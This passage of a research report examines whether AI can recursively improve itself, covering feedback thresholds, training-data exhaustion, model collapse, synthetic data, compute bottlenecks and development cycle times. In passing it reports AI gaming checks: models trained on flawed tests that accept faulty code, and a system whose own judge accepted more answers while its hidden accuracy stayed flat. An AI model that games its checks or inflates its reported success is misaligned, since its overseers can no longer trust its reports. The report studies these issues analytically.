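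*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes such a rise and fall with a reproduction number. This number works like k in Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, so gains compound when it is above one and fade when it is below one. It equals the research gain from each improvement, multiplied by the share of that gain that reaches the next AI system, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder.

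Apart from delays, this is the same condition that Cunningham and colleagues use. In the three cases in the first table, the reproduction numbers would be 0.5, 1 and 1.33. Burtsev's version makes it easier to see where gains get lost. For example, if an AI system proposes many improvements but reviewers can check only a few, most of the potential gain never reaches the next model.

Burtsev then assumes that progress gets harder as capability approaches the limit of current methods. In his simulations, AI without any feedback takes 24 years to reach general intelligence and 96 to reach superintelligence. With moderately strong feedback, the reproduction number rises from 0.75 to just above one, then drops below one again well before general intelligence arrives. The feedback during, before and after this short period cuts the two times to about 13 and 25 years. Even weak feedback that never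 raises the number above one brings superintelligence forward by 22 years.

Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate how the model behaves, so they aren't forecasts, but they suggest that crossing the threshold may matter less than people assume. This is because a loop can save many years without reaching the threshold, or pass it and perhaps have only a brief effect. More researchers or chips would also speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so a laboratory can move very fast while its loop is below the threshold.

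His model also allows several laboratories to pass the threshold together when none would alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's discoveries, through published papers or people changing jobs, the number for the pair is 1.1. Measurements inside one company could miss this.

Delays limit how fast a loop can accelerate even when its reproduction number stays above one. If the reproduction number is 1.33 and an improvement takes six months to affect research, then by Burtsev's formula the effect of a small extra gain takes at least 14 months to double, no matter how many people or chips a laboratory has.

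Ord explains why delays also rule out some of the most dramatic predictions. When the total elasticity is 1.2, as in the last row of the first table, successive tenfold gains take 24 months, 15 months, then less than 10. If this pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite within five and a half years. This result assumes that feedback is instantaneous. A real loop proceeds in steps, and if there is a shortest possible time for a step, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Growth could keep speeding up as long as each step brought a larger percentage gain than the last, but efficiency would never become infinite.

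Ord finds a different path plausible. As AI does more of the research, each pass through the loop takes less time and progress accelerates. Once developers can't shorten the loop any further, capability grows at a very high but steady percentage rate. Finally, capability levels off, perhaps because chips or training data limit it. This could happen far below any ultimate limit on intelligence, and two intelligence explosions that started from different systems might stop at different levels.

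He also argues that a record of returns over a limited period can't show whether growth will become infinite, because that depends on what happens at levels of capability no one has reached. Extending today's estimates far into the future has the same problem. In their METR note, the two authors list bottlenecks that could end an acceleration early, including data and computing for experiments, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a rapid acceleration that lasts.

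### Narrow research skill and broad capability

These conditions all concern the skills AI needs to improve AI, so the loop could accelerate without AI improving as fast at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help find better algorithms, which alone feed back into the loop, from the broad capabilities that determine what AI can do for the economy.

Broad capability will accelerate as well only if better algorithms keep improving it by roughly as much as before. Suppose the total elasticity for algorithmic efficiency is 1.2, but each 1% rise in efficiency weakens its effect on broad capability by 0.3%. After efficiency has risen tenfold, it is growing about 1.6 times as fast as at the start, while broad capability is growing about a fifth more slowly. A laboratory could therefore honestly report a self-sustaining loop while its products were improving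 more slowly than before.

There is good reason to expect at least some gap, because much of the work on training code is easy to check, and AI does best at that kind of work. Naam expects superhuman AI in easily checked fields, including formal mathematics and parts of programming, but doubts that it will lead to superhuman judgement elsewhere. He thinks runaway progress to broad superintelligence would need a major conceptual breakthrough.

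The choice of measure can make the gap harder to see. Ord points out that several models of an intelligence explosion track efficiency, so they show explosive growth in the amount of AI labour, not in the intelligence of each AI system. Measures of performance can also mislead. Ord's earlier point was that even an infinite time horizon would not show that AI had equalled people in all areas.

A narrow loop might still spread to all other fields. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to improve benchmark scores could discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while people use it. Either discovery would help in fields where progress is now slow. Without one, slow data collection may keep the loop from spreading, as Tadepalli objected earlier.

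## Is training data running out, or can AI now supply its own?

Training data hasn't run out yet. The largest training sets with well-documented sizes contain about an eighth as many tokens as the human text that forecasters consider usable, and AI models wrote a large share of some recent sets. Models can also produce data that improves them, at least in fields where a program can check the answers. For a self-sustaining loop, improved models would also have to produce better data for their successors, and few studies have tested whether they do.

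### When would the human text run out?

Training sets have grown much faster than the supply of human writing. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated that there were about 9 trillion words of high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and filtered web pages. The largest training sets already had about 2 trillion words and were growing by more than 50% a year, while the stock of high-quality text grew by 4% or 5%. They concluded that if the trend continued, developers would almost surely use up the high-quality text before 2027. Lower-quality text would last until between 2030 and 2050.

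In April 2024, Stanford's AI Index repeated the warning that companies could run out of text within months. But as Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast* reported, Epoch AI, where the forecast came from, was already revising it. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, an update under the same title, estimated the stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. (A token is about 0.8 of an English word.)

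The estimate grew mostly because of two findings by other researchers, not because of new writing. Carefully filtered web pages can train models better than curated books and papers, which multiplied the estimate by five. Models can also go through the same text several times without much loss, which multiplied it by another two to five. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) separately estimated the usable English text at perhaps 40 to 90 trillion tokens.

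On their new figures, Villalobos and colleagues gave an 80% chance that developers would reach the end of the stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. A short calculation gives nearly the same date. Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the stock. If training sets grow 2.4 times a year, as Villalobos and colleagues estimated, the largest will reach 300 trillion tokens after:

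log(300 ÷ 15) ÷ log(2.4) ≈ 3.4 years

A stock of 300 trillion tokens would be used up in the autumn of 2027. In their model the stock also grows, to about 400 trillion tokens, which moves the date to early 2028. Because training sets grow exponentially, even a large error in the size of the stock changes the date by only a few years. A stock of 100 trillion tokens would have lasted 2.2 years from April 2024, and one of 1,000 trillion would last 4.8. The growth rate of training sets is uncertain too. Epoch AI estimates that those for language models have grown 3.7 times a year since 2010, and at that rate developers would have used up 300 trillion tokens by the summer of 2026.

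Published training-set sizes have not kept growing at either rate. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in April 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, 2.4 times as many as Llama 3 a year earlier. But the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger of its two V4 models on only 33 trillion, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Even the slower trend implied more than 80 trillion by then. Epoch AI's table lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but only 23 trillion for a smaller model OpenAI released the same day, so the larger figure is hard to interpret. Developers of the strongest models mostly keep the size of their training sets secret.

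Good text may be getting scarce, or developers may now gain more by spending extra compute on post-training. Running out of text wouldn't stop progress immediately. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers could keep enlarging their models without adding training data, with gains equivalent to using up to 100 times more compute before they levelled off. Cunningham and colleagues cite researchers who expect a lack of high-quality data to hold AI back, but also a study arguing that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the data they have, in which case data would not become a bottleneck.

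More human-written text would be expensive or hard to use. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Private messages and closed social media platforms hold a few times as much text as the public web, but using them would violate privacy and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day by 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. AI can easily supply enough text, but it's less obvious that models can learn much from it.

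### What happens when models train on their own output?

In 2023 several groups of researchers warned that models get worse when they train on text from earlier models, an effect known as model collapse. The best-known account is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues first circulated in 2023. They warned that each generation of models loses some information about what people originally wrote, so the output becomes more uniform and less realistic.

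Chance alone can cause this. Suppose an expression appears in one sentence out of a million, and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If the model writes a million sentences for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the expression. The expression is then missing from the successor's training data, and from that of any later model trained only on the successor's output.

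Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, reproduced the effect and found a way to avoid it. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size for the next model, which they trained from scratch. When the new stories replaced the old ones, errors rose with every generation, and an eighth-generation model wrote about "Grandma's possibilitant". When they added the new stories to all the earlier ones, including the originals, errors stayed level or fell. Extra data alone did not prevent the decline, because models trained on equally large collections of purely AI-written stories still got worse, though more slowly.

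For a simple linear model, Gerstgrasser and colleagues could prove why accumulating data helps. If new data replace the old, each generation adds as much error as the first, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, the newest batch makes up half of the data in the second generation, a third in the third, and so on. Its random errors shift the model by only that fraction, and they add to the squared error by the square of the fraction:

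1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

The error therefore never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first model, however many generations follow.

Frontier models are thousands of times larger than the ones in this experiment, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote even the original stories. In a different kind of model that generates pictures of faces, accumulating data only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses disappeared.

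*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) objects that mixing real and synthetic data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Position* (2025) replies that collapse isn't inevitable if data accumulate, even when the real share falls towards zero. Much of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. The first paper compares a mixture with the same amount of purely real data, which isn't an option for a company that has run out of human text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask instead whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next. Synthetic text can be worse than human text, token for token, and still do no lasting harm when developers add it to their existing data.

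Neither side recommends giving up human data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as inevitable when each generation of models trains only on synthetic data, and reports that including enough real data lessens it.

### How do models make useful data?

The experiment with children's stories used whatever the models wrote, but developers usually ask for particular kinds of text and filter the results. They use much of this text in pre-training, having models rephrase human writing to produce it. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a training mix of 20 trillion tokens, more than 8 trillion of them synthetic. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens are rephrased web text, and most of the others are multilingual text and computer code. Rephrasing adds few new facts, but it can present the same fact more clearly or in several ways.

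Some training data depend less on existing text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) calls data "semi-synthetic" when they are rewritten web pages or solutions to existing problems, generated or corrected by a model. In fully synthetic data, a model writes both the problem and the solution.

*It's All Training* (2026) describes an entirely synthetic training set generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Small models trained on it scored higher for factual accuracy than others of their size, despite using 10 to 140 times fewer tokens. One of them declined to answer questions on about 67% of subjects outside those articles, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on web text. These results suggest that developers can get much more out of a small amount of good human text. They don't refute the warnings about model collapse, because the process ran for only one generation and started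 from human-written articles.

A weaker model can also learn by imitating a stronger one, which is called distillation. This can greatly improve the weaker model at low cost, but it can't by itself produce a model better than the best existing one, because a perfect copy would only match the original. A company behind its competitors may improve very quickly this way, and its progress could look like recursive self-improvement even though the new abilities came from someone else's model.

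DeepSeek uses distillation to combine skills. For V4, it trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. It then had a single model write its own answers and trained it to choose each next token more as the specialists would. The combined model may be more useful than any one specialist, but the specialists acquired their skills by other means, including reinforcement learning.

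To become better than the source of its training data, a model needs information that the source's typical output doesn't contain. The simplest way to add it is to filter out wrong answers. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving any problem of a certain kind on each attempt. If it tries each problem 50 times, it will find at least one correct answer for 99.5% of them (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). A program discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest, which are far better than its usual output. Some of these solutions will still reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and the model can't learn this way from problems it never solves.

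Reinforcement learning turns this into a continuous process. DeepSeek used one such method for its reasoning model R1 in 2025, and again for V4's specialists. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, and four of 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

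A model therefore needs problems at the edge of its ability, and it runs out of them as it improves. Absolute Zero and R-Zero address this by having the model write its own problems. In R-Zero, according to Chen and colleagues' survey of 1,250 papers, a "challenger" poses problems just within the reach of a "solver". Both start from the same model and improve together, and no person supplies any tasks. Agent0 applies the same idea to tasks that require tools. These systems still depend on human text because they start from a pre-trained model, although the survey calls them "zero-data".

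They also break down easily. One study in the survey concludes that they collapse by default unless developers control what enters the training set and tie the score to something real. Even a reliable score may not prevent a breakdown. In another study, models practised writing code that a program could check, and their success rate rose and then fell within the same training run, sometimes almost to zero.

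### Does this work outside mathematics and code?

Most self-improving systems rely on answers that a machine can check. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counted 45 self-improving systems from 2022 to August 2026. In 31 of them, improvement depended on a target such as a test suite or an answer key. The other 14 had no answer key and instead used an outcome, such as whether the system succeeded at a task in its environment. The count doesn't show how much those 14 improved.

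Developers can extend these methods by building more training environments, and AI can help write the code for the tasks and their scorers. Chen and colleagues describe a project in which agents that operate a computer generate new training examples from their own failures, along with a way to check each example. Automatic checks have also let models practise writing programs that work with geographical data. Both are still computer tasks, but they cover more kinds of work than mathematical puzzles do.

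AI-written teaching material isn't always useful. Some agents load written procedures, called skills, for certain kinds of task. On a benchmark called SkillsBench, procedures written by people raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while AI-written ones made no measurable difference. Researchers are now trying to close the gap by testing AI-written procedures and having models revise them. Loading a procedure is different from training on it, but the result suggests that a model can be good at a task without being good at teaching it.

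Some models have improved without an outside scorer. In Self-Verified Distillation, a model starts with questions but no answers. It judges its own solutions, trains on those it accepts, and gets better at mathematics, science and coding. This can work as long as the model is better at recognising a good solution than at producing one. Once it can no longer tell its good answers from its bad ones, further training is unlikely to help.

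Checks are much slower in robotics, because a machine has to try each action in the physical world or in an accurate simulation. In medicine or business, the result of a decision may take years to appear. Models can write any number of imaginary clinical trials, but these can't show whether a new drug works. This supports Tadepalli's objection about slow data collection.

The cost of data also changes when AI produces it. In 2024 the leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and Villalobos and colleagues expected data to become the larger expense if it grew scarce. But generating and scoring practice answers takes compute, so a shortage of human text could increase spending on chips instead. People still have to check that the environments reward the right thing. The audit of AI-written kernels showed how often a standard test can accept faulty work, and a model trained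 on such a test will learn to produce more faulty work.

### What would a data loop look like?

In a real data loop, each model would be a better source of training data than the one before. Rising benchmark scores can't establish this, because each new model may also have had more compute or better human data. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a fairer comparison, called a swap test. To apply it to data, researchers would give an older and a newer model the same budget to produce a training set. They would then train two identical copies of a third model, one on each set, and test both on tasks that nobody had used to choose the data.

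Few studies are this strict. Among 90 studies of systems that their developers describe as recursively self-improving, 26 claimed that the procedure for making improvements had got better. Only four compared an earlier version with a later one from the same starting point and with the same budget. Only 22% of the 90 checked the results of at least two reruns of the whole process, so some of the reported gains may have been luck. The audit also cites a system whose own judge accepted more and more of its answers while its accuracy on hidden questions stayed the same.

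A swap test would have to cover several generations of models to show that the loop was sustaining itself. Suppose data from the first model cut the compute needed to train the third model to a given level by 20%, data from the second cut it by 30%, and data from the third cut it by 40%. Each model would then produce better training data than the last, and the gains would not be shrinking. If the savings were 20%, 30% and 31%, AI-made data would still be valuable, but the gains from one generation to the next would be running out. Measuring savings in compute also avoids relying on benchmark points, which have no natural unit.

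The amount of human work in each round also matters. People may write the first problems, repair the scorers or remove bad examples. If each round needs as many hours of expert work as the last, the loop still depends on people and can't easily outpace them. Companies could make this easier to track by publishing how many hours of paid expert work went into each model's training data and what share of its environments AI built.

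The data also must not come from a stronger model outside the loop. If a laboratory's second model learns from a competitor's better one, its data may well improve, but the laboratory would need to find an even better model to repeat the gain. The company with the best model has no better one to learn from, so its successive models would be the clearest place to look for a data loop.

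## How long does it take to produce a better model, and what sets the pace?

In early 2025, frontier models usually came one to two years apart, and the main training run took about three months of that time, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Most of the cycle was spent on other work, especially research and experiments. AI can already make some of this work much faster, but the full cycle speeds up by less because experiments and training runs also need time on chips.

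### The stages of a cycle

No company publishes how long its research and experiments take. Researchers test their ideas mostly on models much smaller than the one they plan to build. The stages overlap, since researchers can work on the next recipe while the current model is still training.

The length of pre-training is easier to estimate. Chan and colleagues say current training runs take three months or more, and consider them the most important part of the process that simply takes time. A round of post-training is usually shorter.

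Testing overlaps with post-training, because developers use post-training to fix the problems they find in testing. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so post-training and testing together took about seven months. Its releases in 2026 were much closer together, so it must now spend less time on these stages or work on several models at once.

### Why more releases don't mean a faster cycle

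After GPT-4, OpenAI took eight months to release its next major version, GPT-4 Turbo. In 2026 it released GPT-5.6 in July, then GPT-6, then GPT-6.2 in November, so new versions came about two months apart.

Whether Anthropic has sped up depends on which models count. In 2023 it released Claude, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 about four months apart. Two of its larger steps since then, Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, were five months apart, which suggests no speed-up. But it also released smaller updates, such as Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which differ by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the best models gain 15 points a year, that is less than a month of progress.

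Companies can release models more often by repeatedly post-training the same base model, which is the network that comes out of pre-training. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 this way in January 2025, starting from the base model of V3, which it had released less than a month earlier. If a company needs 12 months to produce each base model but releases a new post-trained version every two months, it releases six models a year without producing base models any faster.

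These versions can still be real improvements. Chan and colleagues describe repeated post-training as a possible way to avoid long training runs, but say it's unclear how much it can improve a model. If post-training stops improving one base model, the company has to wait for the next one.

Training pauses in 2026 make release dates even harder to interpret. The Free Press Journal reported in August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models, and Anthropic also paused some of its training that year. If a company normally releases a model every six months, and a one-month pause delays one model but not its successor, the intervals before and after the delayed model would be seven months and five. The second interval would be 29% shorter than the first even though development hadn't sped up.

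### If only the researchers get faster

How much AI shortens the cycle depends on how much of it consists of people's work. Suppose a cycle takes 15 months and research labour accounts for 40% of it, or six months. If AI makes that labour ten times as fast, the six months shrink to about 18 days, but the other nine months remain. The whole cycle speeds up by a factor of:

1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.56

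A second tenfold gain would shorten the cycle by only another 6%, and even instant research labour would make the cycle only 1.67 times as fast. The 40% is an example, since companies haven't published the real share.

The AI Futures Project calculated from METR's findings at Anthropic that AI alone had multiplied the rate of progress by about 1.7, slightly more than the maximum in this example. If that is right, either labour takes up more than 40% of the cycle or AI also helps in ways other than speeding up labour. For instance, faster code can shorten an experiment. Researchers with more time can also test more ideas, so that a cycle of the same length produces a better model.

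### Is compute for experiments the limit?

AI could increase the supply of research labour far more than tenfold. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one company's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. If labour grew a thousandfold and the chips for experiments stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much compute for testing ideas. The extra researchers would help only if good thinking can replace some experiments.

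Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute can replace staff, using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff in those years, so if companies can easily replace one with the other, they should have bought much more compute per employee. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution. A value above one means staff and compute can largely replace each other, while a value below one means extra staff or compute is of little use without more of the other.

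In their first version, Whitfill and Wu counted all research compute equally and estimated an elasticity of 2.58, so when wages rise 10% relative to the price of compute, companies use about 28% more compute per employee. On this estimate, a shortage of chips would not by itself prevent AI researchers from sustaining an acceleration.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, so that each experiment becomes more expensive as those runs grow:

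number of frontier experiments = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

Here x is how many times smaller than a full-size run an experiment can be while still giving reliable conclusions. If experiments a thousandth of full size are enough, x is 1,000. More efficient algorithms don't increase x, because they improve the experiments and the frontier run equally. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

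The same data can support both answers because companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, and what that implies depends on which price is used. A unit of compute became cheaper, and when buyers spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper, they are probably using it to replace something else. But the cost of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. If companies still spent a larger share on experiments, they probably couldn't do without them.

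If the second version is right, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has a limit on how fast it can progress, however many AI researchers it runs. The feedback condition could then hold only if earlier discoveries made later ones so much easier that progress would accelerate even with a fixed human staff. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. Each comes from only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption holds constant the number of frontier experiments, which the second version depends on. The true ratio may be very different, since about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and similar runs, according to a later estimate. A different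 ratio would not change the elasticities if it was stable, but both could be wrong if it changed much over time. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Can researchers manage with smaller or better experiments?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that a compute limit probably wouldn't take effect until an acceleration was well under way. It starts by asking how much faster AI progress could go with unlimited research labour and today's chips. If labour and compute matter equally at the start, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, the standard formula gives:

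maximum speed-up = 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

An estimate of about 0.7 from American manufacturing implies a maximum speed of five to six times today's. A value of 0.83 raises the maximum to about 32 times, and a value of one or above implies no maximum. Forethought considers any maximum below ten times implausible. Unlimited numbers of superhuman researchers could choose better ideas, design more informative experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Manufacturing data may exaggerate the limit, because a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment.

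Manufacturing data also show what happens when a factory hires more workers, rather than much smarter ones. The median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI would progress six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee, instead of its median one. Economists usually see the ratio of labour to capital change by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several powers of ten.

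Forethought also points out that when better algorithms make training twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability with the same compute. This doesn't help if the experiments have to keep up with the frontier, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version. But over ten years the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world's chips could run considerably fewer near-frontier experiments, and algorithmic progress doesn't seem to have slowed.

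This is good evidence that progress doesn't strictly depend on the number of frontier experiments. Research staffs also grew quickly, which may have made up for the shortage of experiments, but in that case labour partly replaced them. The evidence doesn't show that labour could keep replacing experiments if it grew a thousandfold.

Small experiments are useful only if their results also hold for large models. Whether they do is a key point of disagreement about a software intelligence explosion, according to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* Past algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) accounted for a 6,930-fold improvement in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything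 else a factor of about 2.6. One of the scale-dependent innovations was replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with Transformers.

A researcher who compared the two at only one small size might have dismissed the Transformer as a minor improvement, but training both at several small sizes could have shown that its advantage grew with size. Chan and colleagues report that researchers can already make some predictions about large models from very small ones, and that better prediction methods may be possible. AI might therefore reduce the need for large experiments by improving these methods, even without finding a better training algorithm.

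Even a partial dependence on compute could prevent AI progress from accelerating with a fixed number of chips. According to a summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), compute may contribute about two thirds of research output. This would cut the effective return to research to about a third of its value, below the level of one needed for acceleration. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that, despite these limits, software could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

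Companies could test this directly. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper test, asking managers to estimate how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling both helped far more than doubling either one, the need to run experiments would probably limit what extra AI researchers could add. The answers would be opinions, but these managers already decide how to divide researchers and chips.

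### Would retraining stop an acceleration?

Even with enough chips for experiments, developers still have to train each new base model. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI research were fully automated, returns stayed at recent estimates and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks, which is less than half as long as a single training run takes now.

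Forethought argues that retraining would slow an acceleration but not stop it, because developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a more capable model in the same time, or an equally capable one in half the time. Forethought's best guess is that without retraining, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of research doubled. With retraining, it would have to double a sixth time to halve the training time as well, so the pace of the full cycle would take about 20% longer to double.

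The slowdown from retraining is larger in more extreme scenarios. If one doubling of efficiency would otherwise be enough to double the pace of research, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings.

Retraining matters even more if companies automate research suddenly, before they have shortened their training runs. In a second calculation, Forethought assumed that progress was already about ten times as fast as in early 2025, but that the first fully automated researcher had still taken 100 days to train. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in Forethought's model. Infinite capability is a simplification that marks the end of the acceleration.

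| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take three to three and a half times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs become much shorter beforehand or companies make large gains without retraining. These gains could come from post-training, better tools around the model or cheaper inference.

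Forethought calls this a rough research note, and the calculations assume that developers find enough improvements to keep going. They also leave out testing. If each model needed two months of safety tests that nobody could speed up, the cycle would take at least two months, however efficient training became.

### How quickly is training becoming more efficient?

Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves range from less than 2× a year to about 60×. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, and Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives one of the lowest. Most others are between 2× and 4×, though Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a higher figure for the whole process of building a model.

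| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 1.5 to 2.5 times | pre-training, on small models and at the frontier |
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | training with the same data and model size |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2.5 times | time to reach GPT-2's pre-training performance |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | the whole process, including post-training |
| MIRI | about 60 times | least training compute of any model to reach a given benchmark score |

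Over a 15-month cycle, training becomes four times as efficient if efficiency triples each year, and almost 170 times as efficient if it grows 60-fold each year.

The estimates differ partly because they include different improvements. Gundlach's low figure leaves out gains from better data. A benchmark score also reflects post-training, so a model can reach the same score with less training compute even if pre-training hasn't become more efficient.

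MIRI measured "catch-up" progress, the rate of decline in the compute needed to match an existing level of ability. For each level of an index of benchmark scores, it looked at which models reached that level with the least compute. A later developer can learn from a stronger model's answers, so catching up may take much less compute than getting there first. The figure of 60 also depends on how much weight each level receives. In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, the rates for three of the levels work out at 16 to 26 times a year, and one commenter thought even these might be slightly high. The analysis leaves out models whose training compute is secret, which probably include some of the most efficient.

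*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that do roughly agree. They imply that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, which is a factor of about three or four a year. One of the three is a guess by Dario Amodei, and another uses the prices of finished models, so they don't independently confirm the same quantity. The disagreement over this rate matters because the rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations of a software explosion.

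The long-run trend is clearer for small models because anyone can repeat the test. The time needed to reach GPT-2's pre-training performance fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year (700^(1/7) ≈ 2.5).

The public NanoGPT speed record shows how uneven such progress can be. Contestants all use the same kind of machine, with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to about three minutes in January 2025. This fifteenfold gain was far faster than the long-run trend, and later gains were slower. It also came before AI agents could do much of the work, so a sudden improvement in the record is weak evidence of recursive self-improvement, even now that agents compete with people at the task.

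### Signs of a training loop

If each model helped to build the next one faster, a company with a fixed number of chips and staff would take less and less time to make equal gains over several generations. One such gain could be halving the training compute needed for a given level of ability. If the first halving took 12 months, the second nine and the third seven, that would be good evidence of recursive self-improvement. If they took 12, nine and ten months, the faster second halving might have come from one good idea.

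No leading AI company holds its compute fixed. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. With about 90 times the budget, it should be able to run more experiments and finish a given training run sooner, even without help from AI. Outsiders would have to adjust for this growth before attributing a shorter development cycle to recursive self-improvement.

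They would also need to measure full cycles separately from rounds of post-training. A loop could exist in post-training alone, with each version of a model helping to produce the next from the same base. To test for this, they would check whether each equal gain took less time than the last without a new base model.

The length of the main training run would be another useful sign. If research became much faster while training still took three months, training would take up a growing share of the cycle, and companies would have a strong reason to shorten it. If runs shrank to a few weeks without using more chips, and models still improved as much each time, that would fit Forethought's account of an acceleration. If runs stayed at three months, that would suggest companies still gained more from training larger models than from training them sooner.

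Companies could allow these comparisons without revealing their methods by publishing when each base model's training began and ended, how much compute each stage used, and when they paused. METR has seen some data on training and compute inside Anthropic, so outside evaluators could check such a record even if the company kept parts of it confidential.

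## Can AI shorten the time it takes to make better chips and more of them?

AI now helps engineers design chips, and it may have helped one recent design reach the factory in half the usual time. But AI has done much less to speed up manufacturing and testing, or the supply of the memory and electricity that new chips need. The supply of AI computing power has grown very fast since 2022, mainly because companies have spent more on chips.

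### From a design to a working data centre

To design a new chip, engineers plan its main parts, write code that describes its logic, check the logic for errors, and arrange billions of transistors and wires so that signals arrive on time. Their work ends at tape-out, when they send the finished design to a factory. Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* puts the typical time for an advanced chip at 18 to 24 months, and often longer. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* puts it at two to three years.

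The factory then needs several months to make the first chips, because each silicon wafer goes through hundreds of steps. Engineers test these samples with real software and may have to revise the design if they find a serious fault. After that, production has to grow. By Epoch AI's sales estimates, Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up about 20% of spending on AI chips in late 2024, when they went on sale, about 60% two quarters later and almost 80% after a year.

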